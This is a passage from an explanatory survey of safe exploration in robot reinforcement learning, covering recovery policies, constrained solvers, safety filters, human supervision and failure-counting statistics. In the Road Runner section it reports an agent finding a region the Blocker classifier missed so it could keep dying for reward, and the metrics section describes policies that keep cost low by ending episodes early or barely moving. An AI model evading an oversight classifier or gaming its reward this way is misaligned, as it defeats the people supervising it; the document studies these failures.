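The team trained HalfCheetah (the two-legged runner), Ant (the simulated creature whose shape the Open Ant copies) and a simulated Unitree Go1. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

| Method | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no takeovers | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL's records | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
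| The same, with a penalty for takeovers | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

PPO had 255, 43 and 21 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on the three robots, and SafeExplorer's final reward matched or exceeded PPO's. The second and third rows use SafeExplorer's trigger and recovery policy, and take only their way of recording takeovers from Recovery RL and Yang and colleagues' quadruped method, so they don't measure the original methods.

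The reductions on Ant and Go1 shrink to factors of 2.0 and 2.8 if they include the recovery policies' own falls while learning (17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on Go1). The reductions grow again if several training runs share the same recovery policy.

Even without those earlier falls, the counts are too high for most hardware. The Go1 runs correspond to about 44 hours of movement, so 830 falls is roughly one every three minutes.

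### When the recovery policy often fails

Ant's recovery policy was weak because training had penalised the strong motor commands needed to regain balance. With the two other recovery methods, the robot fell more often than with no takeovers and learned almost nothing. Its final rewards were 76 and 70, compared with 259 for PPO and 2,698 for SafeExplorer. The robot kept getting into positions from which the recovery policy could not save it, and the task policy never learned to avoid them.

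The team tested SafeExplorer's parts separately. The second and third rows below average five runs and the others ten.

| Version | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps counted | 165 | 4,505 | 2,844 |
| Recovery steps left out | 306 | 50,011 | 972 |
| Left out, with the value formula | 73 | 35,481 | 926 |
| Left out, with imitation | 72 | 662 | 626 |
| All three parts | 15 | 866 | 830 |

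On Ant, using the unbiased gradient alone made results much worse, because the task policy then learned nothing directly from the recovery steps. The improvement came from imitation. The value formula reduced falls on HalfCheetah, but adding it to imitation had no clear effect on the other two robots.

Leaving the recovery steps out of the gradient still mattered when combined with imitation. When the team put them back in as the task policy's own actions, learning collapsed, with about 102,000 falls on Go1. The task policy assigned those actions such low probabilities that the probability ratios in PPO's update became extremely large.

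The team also replayed the recovery policy from every takeover in one Ant run with imitation and one without.

| | Takeovers | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| With imitation | 16,366 | 91.3% |
| Without imitation | 35,150 | 70.4% |

These figures imply about 1,400 failed recoveries with imitation and 10,400 without. Imitation halved the number of takeovers, and the remaining ones started from positions the recovery policy could handle better.

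A recovery policy that fails too often can increase the number of falls. On Walker2D, a two-legged robot that falls quickly, PPO averaged about 38,000 falls. SafeExplorer reduced this to about 9,600 with a recovery policy that saved the robot in 97 per cent of test cases. With policies that saved it in 72 and 58 per cent, the robot fell about 120,000 and 116,000 times and barely learned the task. The test used 200 simulated states from which the robot would otherwise almost always fall, so a team can identify and reject a weak recovery policy before training begins.

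### Constrained solvers that missed their limits

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian use no recovery policy. They try to solve the constrained problem directly, with a cost of 1 for each fall. CPO restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian penalises falls and raises the penalty while the cost is above the limit.

The *SafeExplorer* team set the limit at 0.05 falls per episode. At the end of training, the average costs were as follows.

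| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

On Go1, CPO's cost was 19 times the limit, and nearly every episode ended in a fall. It had more than twice as many falls as ordinary PPO and about a tenth of the reward.

*SafeExplorer* attributes these failures to the method rather than to poor tuning. But the team mostly used default settings for both solvers and did not tune them for each robot, so better settings might have helped. Other studies had similar trouble. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues could not get CPO to converge on their drone tasks. In Cao and colleagues' simulated quadruped task, a Lagrangian method broke the safety limits about 17,800 times, compared with 1,900 for an algorithm that did not account for them.

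The comparison is less one-sided on the other two robots. HalfCheetah fell about as rarely with either solver as with SafeExplorer, though the solvers earned less reward. Ant fell 838 times with CPO and 866 times with SafeExplorer. CPO also avoided the 17,723 falls that occurred while training a recovery policy, because it didn't need one. A team that cared only about the total number of falls would choose CPO for Ant, though it earned less than half the reward.

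The team also tried counting the steps outside the safe region and limiting the count to 5 per episode. Both solvers met this limit on Ant, but the Ant still fell at least 8,000 times with each solver, because it can spend very little time outside the region and still fall.

### Switching recovery off

In the two-step example, the long stride earns 12 points with the recovery policy. Without it, the task policy would earn an average of $2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 4$. Suppose a short stride always leads to a total of 6. The long stride is then the better choice only when the recovery policy is available. Even an unbiased gradient for $J^{\text{mix}}$ favours the long stride, so the finished policy may depend on the recovery policy.

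To check for this, *SafeExplorer* disabled recovery and tested the task policy alone. These figures are averages over ten training runs, with exploration still on.

| Robot | Return with recovery | Return without | Falls per episode without |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0.12 |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 0.39 |

HalfCheetah no longer needed the recovery policy. Ant earned the same return without it but still fell in about one in eight episodes, so the average return alone would have made it look safe. Without the recovery policy, Go1's return dropped by 11 per cent and it fell in about four in ten episodes, even though episodes lasted at most ten seconds.

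A theorem in the paper limits the difference between the two returns:

$$|J - J^{\text{mix}}| \le \frac{2 r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta ,$$

where $\beta$ is the share of time that the task policy alone would spend outside the safe region, with later steps counting for less. With $r_{\max} = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier is 200,000. On Ant, the measured $\beta$ was 0.00024, which gives a bound of 48 points. On Go1 it was 0.032, which gives 6,400 points, more than the robot's whole return. The theorem therefore says nothing useful about Go1, and only a test with recovery switched off can show how much the policy depends on it.

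The Walker2D policy depended on recovery most. Takeovers cut its falls during training by three quarters, but its reward dropped from 636 to 260 when the team switched recovery off. A policy trained by PPO with no recovery earned about 860 in the same test.

### Keep the safeguard, or train a policy to do without it

One option is to keep the safeguard running for as long as the robot is in use. The safeguard here is a filter that corrects unsafe actions, often with the smallest change that makes them safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training and using a policy with the same filter need not lower the best performance the policy can reach. *FAITH* (2026) trains its task policy through a filter and puts both on the robot together. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the filter, and reports that the task policy learns tactics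 that avoid needless corrections.

But a filter needs computing time and accurate information about the robot's state. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, argue that both are scarce on a humanoid, so they use a filter only during training in simulation. Their filter is a *control barrier function*, which limits how quickly the robot may approach danger. If $h$ is the distance to an obstacle, its velocity $v$ must satisfy

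$$\nabla h \cdot v \ge -\alpha h .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the robot can approach at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but only up to 0.25 metres per second from half a metre away. If the policy outputs 1.5 metres per second at 2 metres, the filter reduces that to 1 metre per second. The reward also includes a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so the policy learns to output safe speeds itself.

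They tested this on 1,000 simulated courses with obstacles.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained with only the filter performed worse when the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. The filter prevented violations during training, but nearly all of the ability to perform without it came from the penalty. Even the best policy failed on 7.3 per cent of courses without the filter, compared with 1.0 per cent with it. A real Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed 30-centimetre stairs without a filter, but all its training took place in simulation.

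Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. Their filter used a model of the drone to check that a safe path would remain after each command. They varied the weight of a penalty on the filter's corrections. The highest possible return was 250.

| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
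| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

All the policies broke the safety limits when the filter was off, even those whose return did not change. The researchers therefore recommend keeping the filter.

Combining the two options makes sense on a physical robot. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 reduced the drone's return by less than 2 per cent with the filter on, and the policy could still fly the course with the filter off. If a sensor fault disabled the filter, a drone using that policy would be much more likely to stay in the air, though less safe than with the filter working.

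## Human supervision, stopping and resetting

A filter or recovery policy handles only the dangers its designers or training data covered. A person watching the robot can recognise others, such as a cable about to snag, without defining them in advance. The person's actions also affect what the robot learns.

| What the person does | Effect on the robot | What the algorithm can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
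| Watches | None | Nothing |
| Blocks an action | A safe action replaces the proposed one | The proposed action was unacceptable |
| Corrects the robot | The person steers for a few seconds | What to do instead |
| Presses the emergency stop | The episode ends | Something before the stop went wrong |
| Resets the scene | The next episode can begin | Nothing, unless the robot learns to do it itself |

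An emergency stop is safe only if standing still is safe. It suits an arm or a slow car, but a walking robot collapses when the power to its motors is cut.

### Blocking catastrophes in video games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could keep a learning agent from ever causing a catastrophe. They used three Atari games rather than robots, and defined one catastrophic event in each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

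At each step the agent proposed an action. If the action looked catastrophic, a human supervisor substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of the game's reward. Two of the researchers supervised for 4.5 hours, slowing the games down so that they could keep up. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate their decisions and replaced them for another 12 to 24 hours, with the games at full speed. The team set the Blocker's threshold so that it would block some safe actions rather than miss a dangerous one.

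Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when used with other agents, including one trained to seek catastrophes.

The team chose only catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent. In Pong, the person had to notice when the paddle was nearing the bottom of the screen, but did not have to play well. A last-moment action may not prevent a crash if a car has already entered a bend too fast.

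### Why the unprotected agents kept failing

A comparison agent also began under human protection. Afterwards nobody blocked its actions, but it still received penalties for catastrophes. In Pong, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best score any agent achieved, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but its catastrophe rate never fell to zero.

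To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a protected Pong agent *attempted* a catastrophe after it had mastered the game. They varied whether the agent picked actions at random according to its probabilities or always took the most likely one, and whether it was still learning.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.012 | 0.003 |
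| Most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did. The likely explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*. Once an agent avoids a danger, its recent data contain no examples of that danger, and updates that improve other parts of its play can overwrite what it learned about avoiding it. The agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. This experiment tested for forgetting, which Ferguson and Law only suspected in their simulated car.

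Freezing the policy is therefore safe only if the team does it at a good moment. Leaving the Blocker on avoids this problem, because the Blocker does not change when the agent forgets.

### Where the classifier failed

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level than by going on to the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after about 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. That part of the screen looks different from the rest, and the Blocker apparently did not detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an unprotected agent.

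The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 frames of training data. With a retrained Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate for an unprotected agent. At that lower rate, an agent would still die about 1,600 times over 16 million frames.

A learning algorithm that earns reward from an event will tend to find the cases the classifier misses. Testing the classifier on held-back human labels does not reveal these cases, because those labels come from the same early period of play as the training labels.

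### What supervision costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours, or just over two minutes per catastrophe.

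Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the team had started with such an agent, each catastrophic example would have taken 22 hours of watching, and all 120 would have taken about 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents of the time needed perhaps 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimated watching time is at least a year. An algorithm that learns from less data would reach the ledges sooner than these 2017 figures assume, but a more careful agent would still give its supervisor fewer catastrophic examples per hour.

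The same arithmetic applies to preventing robot failures. Suppose a supervisor costs \$40 an hour and prevents three quarters of the failures.

| Dangerous situations | Failures prevented per hour | Cost per prevented failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 per hour | 9 | \$4.44 |
| 1 per hour | 0.75 | \$53 |
| 1 every 20 hours | 0.0375 | \$1,067 |

If a failure costs \$50 to repair, supervision pays for itself until dangerous situations become rarer than about one an hour. If a failure costs \$5,000, supervision pays for itself until they are about 94 hours apart. The extra cost is lower if someone has to be there anyway to reset the scene, and higher if the supervisor's attention wanders during long quiet periods. Like the cap on failures, this calculation should not include injuries.

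Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the person rest while the agent is far from danger. The program that calls the person back must then recognize every new kind of danger. They also suggest agents that seek out catastrophes early, so that the person has more to block per hour. This does little harm in a game, but on hardware the person would have to block every attempt in time.

### A safety driver who ends the episode

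In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) put a learning algorithm in control of a Renault Twizy, a 500-kg two-seater electric car. The car had to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. A safety driver sat inside and took control when the car left its lane and could not recover. Touching the brake, throttle or steering, or pressing the emergency stop, switched the automation off and ended the episode.

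The reward was forward speed, so an episode's total reward was roughly the distance the car covered before the driver stepped in. The algorithm needed no map or definition of a lane, because it relied on the driver's judgement instead. In a simulator, ending episodes before the car had gone far wrong led to a better policy.

With raw camera images, the car learned in 35 episodes and 37 minutes. With compressed images, it took 11 episodes and 15 minutes, then drove the whole route without an intervention. A car that needed an intervention every 250 metres on average would still have about a 37 per cent chance of completing the route once without one.

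The training episodes averaged 8.5 metres with raw images and 18 with compressed ones, so the driver often had to take over. Returning the car to the centre of the lane took about 10 seconds each time. Kendall and colleagues had to limit the exploration noise, since a driver can anticipate small, steady deviations better than large ones. The driver could delete an episode that ended for an unrelated reason, such as another car arriving, so that the algorithm did not learn from it.

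As the car improves, the driver intervenes less often, and the algorithm gets less information about what to avoid. The paper reports distances and interventions but gives no separate count of collisions.

### How reaction time limits what a person can prevent

An episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, which gave the driver time to act. A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

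to stop, where $t_r$ is the driver's reaction time and $a$ is the deceleration. With a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car stops within 3.4 metres from 10 km/h. From 50 km/h it needs 30 metres, and it covers almost half of that before the driver has touched the brake.

Small differences in warning time can greatly change how often a supervisor acts in time. Suppose a supervisor's reaction times are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. The supervisor acts in time in about 84 per cent of cases if the danger is visible one second ahead, but in only about 16 per cent if it is visible 0.6 seconds ahead.

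Some failures happen too fast for a human supervisor to stop. Meng and colleagues labelled the last 100 milliseconds before a humanoid's impact as falling, and a robot at that stage hits the floor before a person notices the fall. Ropes, padding and automatic recovery work better for such failures. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes a quadruped learning in real forests with an automatic safety controller that computes an action 200 times a second.

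Slowing the robot down gives a person more time to intervene. The arm in Josifovski and colleagues' experiment needed at least four seconds to reach a joint limit, which is ample time to stop it. But slowing the arm doesn't help once it has dropped a glass, because the glass falls at the same speed.

### HIL-SERL: correcting a robot arm by hand

When a supervisor corrects a robot's action instead of only blocking it, the learning algorithm also gets an example of a better action. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) builds on earlier work that uses such corrections, and reports that its method needed less expert intervention than an earlier one, PVP. In its simulated driving tests, the "expert" was a trained driving program that intervened according to a fixed rule. The paper measured crash rates in separate tests without the expert, not during learning.

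*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trained real robot arms to insert memory cards, assemble furniture and fit a timing belt over pulleys. A person first demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times, then watched the robot practise and took over with a hand-held controller when the robot got stuck or was heading for a state it could not recover from.

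The algorithm keeps the demonstrations in one data store and the robot's own experience in another, and draws half of every training batch from each. Corrections go into both stores, so they are drawn more often. The robot's own actions before and after a correction go only into the second store.

Luo and colleagues warn against long interventions that finish the task for the robot, and found that short, specific corrections worked better. Suppose the robot would succeed from some position only 10 per cent of the time, but the person always steps in and finishes the task. The data then contain only successes, so the algorithm overestimates how good the position is.

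Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. The finished policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task, while imitation learning averaged 49.7 per cent. Corrections were essential for some tasks. When trained with 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot succeeded in 48 per cent of trials with the memory card and none with a car dashboard.

The paper plots the share of time steps under human control, not the number of interventions. This share fell to zero during training, but the human workload was larger than the curve suggests. The timing-belt robot made 108,000 decisions in episodes of at most 200 decisions each, so there were at least 540 episodes, and a person reset the scene for each one. At ten decisions a second, the policy ran for only about three of the six hours.

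Live correction was impractical for one task, in which the robot used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower. Each episode lasted two seconds, and the whip moved too fast for anyone to redirect it. The robot learned from 30 demonstrations and about 500 episodes of practice instead. A failed attempt toppled the tower, and somebody had to rebuild it.

A low-level controller limited the arms' movements during tasks that involved contact. Luo and colleagues say that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, and the assembled computer started up afterwards. Their main measures are success rate, time per task and intervention rate, none of which counts dropped parts, jams or excessive force.

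### Practice and correction for large robot models

Since 2025, several teams have applied practice and correction to *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models have already been trained on many demonstrations, so they start out acting sensibly and need less exploration than a policy trained from scratch.

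Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, trained such a model to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took control to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate the value $V$ of each situation, which is minus the number of steps left until success, with a very low value for attempts that fail. The *advantage* of a stretch of $N$ steps is

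$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V_{t+N} - V_t ,$$

where each step has a reward of $-1$. If the robot is 100 steps from success and 50 steps later is only 30 away, the advantage is $-50 - 30 + 100 = 20$, because it has saved 20 steps. The model trains on good and bad actions alike, each with a label showing whether its advantage was high enough. When the robot is in use, the team asks the model for high-advantage actions.

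Human corrections always get the favourable label, so the model would learn to imitate even a hesitant correction that took 80 steps to make the same progress and had an advantage of $-10$. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over is disruptive and that even experts' corrections vary in quality. The problem is worse on humanoids, where *ROVE* (2026) describes interventions as often hesitant, inefficient or wrong. Its method estimates the value of mixed-quality data instead of treating every correction as expert work.

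For box assembly, each of two rounds included 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions. People therefore intervened in 720 attempts, and may have done so several times in some of them. If each attempt took ten minutes, the time limit used in testing, the two rounds would take 320 robot-hours. Afterward, the robot completed twice as many boxes per hour. On the hardest laundry and espresso tasks, practice roughly halved the finished policy's failure rate.

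*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) needs much less practice because it leaves the large model unchanged. A small network adjusts the movements that the model proposes, and training discourages large adjustments. The robot practised each task for a few minutes to a few hours, including human interventions, and its success rate on the hardest part of a screw-installation task rose from 20 to 65 per cent.

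*BEE* (2026) also learns how consistent people's corrections are. If a person always lowers a plug to the same height but moves it sideways by varying amounts, the policy stays close to the human example in height and has more freedom sideways. With the same amount of practice data, *BEE* averaged 91.2 per cent success, compared with 57.5 per cent for *RL Token*, and had the lowest intervention rate on all three of its real-world tasks.

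| Work | Learning on the robot | Interventions | Failures during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | 15 or 37 minutes | At most one per episode, over 11 or 35 episodes | No separate count of collisions |
| Luo and colleagues | 1 to 6 hours per task | Share of time, falling to zero | No damage to computer parts, but no count of failures |
| Amin and colleagues, boxes | 1,920 attempts | 720 attempts with interventions | Success rate and speed, with no count of damage |
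| Xu and colleagues | Minutes to a few hours per task | No headline figure | No headline figure |

People labelled the outcome of every attempt in the box-assembly work, so the team could have counted failed attempts, but that count would not show what broke. Whether an intervention should itself count as a failure is a separate decision.

### Learning to reset

Amin and colleagues still relied on people to reset the scene. A robot that could undo its own actions would need less help, and learning to undo them also gives it a way to detect danger.

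Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies together. One attempts the task and the other returns everything to the starting position. Before each action, the algorithm estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it, and the reset policy takes over if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < Q_{\min} .$$

If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the probability of a successful reset. Suppose an arm is pushing a puck and the threshold is 0.4. The arm can push the puck towards the centre of the table if the chance of a successful reset afterwards is 90 per cent, but not towards the edge if the chance is 30 per cent. As the reset policy improves, more actions meet the threshold, so the robot can explore further from its starting position.

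This warning is useful because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. A fall from a cliff, a puck out of reach and a broken part all leave the robot unable to return, which is close to the definition of a catastrophic failure. The warning also comes before the robot is stuck.

In simulation, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training on the puck task and reached the same reward. With a simulated runner on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and earned a higher reward. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without slowing learning.

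The algorithm requires a manual reset only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times. On the puck task, allowing four attempts instead of one reduced manual resets by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter. On hardware, repeated attempts could make things worse, for example if a robot on its back keeps thrashing its legs.

Like a safety critic, the estimate needs examples of failure before it can give a reliable warning. A real robot would also need sensors to detect whether a reset has worked.

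Mobile robots often cannot return to the same starting point between trials. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) describes a six-legged robot that learned without doing so. It had hundreds of movements prepared in a simulation of the undamaged robot. After damage such as the loss of a leg, it tried a movement for a few seconds, updated its predictions and planned the next movement from wherever it stood, taking nearby obstacles into account. Without human help, the physical robot recovered most of its ability to walk.

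Checking whether a robot can return to its starting state does not reliably detect harm. Gluing two parts together is irreversible but may be the goal of the task. An arm that hits a technician and then returns to its starting position passes the reset test, because its sensors record only the arm and the table. *Leave no Trace* also treats all manual resets as equally bad, as a yes-or-no failure label does.

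## Counting failures and comparing methods

The experiments described so far report falls, unsafe events, interventions, manual resets or average costs. Readers can judge whether a method kept failures low only if they know which of these the researchers measured, over how much learning, and what the measure leaves out.

### One log, five measures

Suppose three methods, X, Y and Z, each train a robot arm to plug in a connector. The arm makes ten decisions, or steps, a second. A step is unsafe if the arm presses too hard on the circuit board, and consecutive unsafe steps count as one failure. Bold marks the best value on each measure.

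| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of learning | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Total failures | 40 | **20** | 30 |
| Failures per hour | **2** | 4 | 3 |
| Total unsafe steps | 360 | 360 | 90 |
| Unsafe steps per 1,000 steps | 0.5 | 2 | **0.25** |
| Longest run of unsafe steps | **9** | 18 | 61 |
| Failures before reaching 70% success | 25 | At least 20 | **12** |
| Final success | **90%** | 40% | 80% |

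The total number of failures, $F$, determines the repair bill, and Y has the lowest total. But Y practised for only a quarter as long as X, and we can't tell from its total how often it would have failed if it had continued.

Dividing by time reverses the order, putting X first and Y last. Failures per hour favour long runs, because failures tend to come early and the later hours lower the average. If X had 28 of its 40 failures in the first five hours, it failed more often than Y over the same amount of practice, which is the fairer comparison. An hourly rate can also make a large total look small. The simulated Ant in *SafeExplorer* fell about eight times an hour, but its training lasted the equivalent of 111 hours, so it fell roughly 900 times.

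The *cost rate* is the average cost per step over the whole of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t .$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the whole learning phase. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, $\rho_c$ is the share of steps that were unsafe. Ray and colleagues recommended $\rho_c$ for Safety Gym, alongside the final policy's performance and whether that policy meets its cost limits. Some earlier papers had compared learning curves by eye, preferring methods with fewer or smaller spikes. Ray and colleagues wanted a number that covered everything the agent did while learning, not just its behaviour in separate tests.

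Z ranks first by cost rate because most of its failures lasted a single step. If every failure ends the episode immediately and has a cost of 1, the cost rate equals the number of failures per step and provides no information beyond the hourly rate.

The average cost per episode is easier to distort. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that a robot may keep it low by learning to end its episodes early. At a cost of 0.1 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps costs 100, but one that the robot ends after 50 steps costs 5, which is below the limit of 25 that the paper sets for some of its tasks. The cost rate is 0.1 per step in both cases. *SafeDreamer* (2023) reports both the average cost per episode and the cost rate.

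### The longest run of unsafe steps

The cost rate is the same for 61 brief touches as for one press lasting 61 steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration* proposes a measure that distinguishes them, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), which reflects how long unsafe behaviour continues without a break. In its simplest form, EMCC is the longest run of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over a stage of training. The table uses the longest run in each log.

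Z drops from first place to last. Twenty-nine of its 30 failures lasted a tenth of a second each, but in the other one the arm pressed on the board for 6.1 seconds.

Scoring each stage of training separately can show whether the leading method changes along the way. On one simulated task, where lower scores are better, CPO scored 0.57 early in training and a penalty-based version of SAC scored 0.71. Later in training, the SAC version was ahead, with 0.26 to CPO's 0.35. Each score is an average of only three runs.

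EMCC does not measure how many failures there were. A robot that touched the board a thousand times, for one step each time, would have a longest run of 1 and score better than all three methods. The measure also does not capture damage that happens in an instant, and it cannot distinguish between methods if every failure ends the episode.

### Failures before success, and runs that never succeed

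A team that plans to stop training once the robot is good enough needs to know how many failures to expect by then. *SafeExplorer* calls this *falls-to-success*, the number of falls before a running average of the reward reaches a set level and stays there for a full averaging window. The average has to stay there because a lucky stretch can raise it to that level briefly. Without this requirement, all ten of PPO's Go1 runs would have counted as successful instead of five.

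Method Y never reached 70 per cent success, so we know only that it needs at least 20 failures to get there. Statisticians call such a value *censored*. The true number could be 21 or 2,000, so Y cannot be ranked on this measure against X, which needed 25.

Leaving out the runs that never succeed would make a method look better than it is. Counting their failures as if the runs had succeeded would give a perfect score of zero to a robot that never moved. *SafeExplorer* therefore treats these runs as censored and reports the number of successful runs beside the failure count.

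A comparison of methods needs both the number of runs that succeed and the number of failures before they do. On the simulated HalfCheetah, SafeExplorer reached a reward of 4,800 in three runs out of ten, after 11 to 47 falls. A comparison method with a penalty for takeovers reached it in five out of ten, after 80 to 698 falls. The difference between three and five could easily be due to chance, but SafeExplorer's successful runs had far fewer falls.

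Survival analysis can combine finished and censored runs, but its standard methods assume that the censored runs would have continued like the others, which is a bad assumption for a robot that has stopped moving.

The result also depends on the reward level chosen. At 2,400, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in all ten HalfCheetah runs after about one fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded in nine after about eight. At levels of 2,850 and above, no method had both a higher success rate and fewer falls than SafeExplorer. The team reports results at seven levels for each robot, which makes it harder to select only a level that suits one method.

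Falls-to-success counts only the falls before a robot reaches a set level of performance. SafeExplorer's Ant reached that level after about 24 falls but averaged 866 falls over the whole run. The smaller number is the relevant one only if the team would have stopped training at that point.

### A robot that never fails because it never tries

A fourth method that kept the arm still for ten hours would have a final success rate of 0 per cent, but it would beat X, Y and Z on all four measures: no failures, no failures per hour, a cost rate of zero and no unsafe steps in a row.

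A policy can get a low failure count by accident. In one *SafeExplorer* experiment, nine of ten HalfCheetah runs ended with a negative reward. The paper warns that a collapsed policy barely moves and so barely falls, which means a low count can reflect inactivity instead of safety.

Reporting final performance beside the failure count makes such a method obvious. It also shows trade-offs between methods. For example, X ended with a higher success rate than Z but had ten more failures.

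### What a clean record can show

The earlier survival formula, $(1-p)^n$, also gives the chance of $n$ episodes without a failure. The upper 95 per cent limit on the failure rate $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a robot completes 50 episodes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 5.8 per cent. A robot that fails at that rate would still complete 50 episodes in a row without a failure about one time in twenty.

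| Episodes without a failure | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Medical researchers use a shortcut, the *rule of three*, which puts the limit at $3/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. The 0.05 in the full formula changes with the confidence level. At 99 per cent confidence, 50 clean episodes give a limit of 8.8 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends being flexible about the confidence level in small early trials.

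Some papers report two-sided intervals, which have a slightly higher upper limit than one-sided ones. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives an interval of 0 to 28 per cent for the success rate after no successes in ten trials, and the same interval applies to the failure rate after no failures in ten. According to *Physical AI*, 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is at least 83.2 per cent, so the robot could fail about one time in six.

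The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If a robot completes 300 episodes without a fall, 40 of them on a ramp, its overall fall rate is probably below 1 per cent, but its fall rate on ramps could be as high as 7.5 per cent.

The risk changes from one episode to the next during learning, so the limit applies to the average risk over those episodes. It does not apply to the finished policy, which may be safer, or to the next robot that learns from scratch.

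When researchers report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly they looked for it, and how many people they followed and for how long. For a robot, the corresponding questions are what the sensors could detect and how many hours it ran.

### An interval around a count of 15

Failure counts above zero also vary by chance. If failures happen independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. For a single count of 15, the exact 95 per cent interval for the underlying average is

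$$8.4 \text{ to } 24.7 .$$

A method that averages 8.4 failures per run would have 15 or more in 2.5 per cent of runs, and one that averages 24.7 would have 15 or fewer equally often. A method with 15 failures in one run may therefore be no better than a method with 22.

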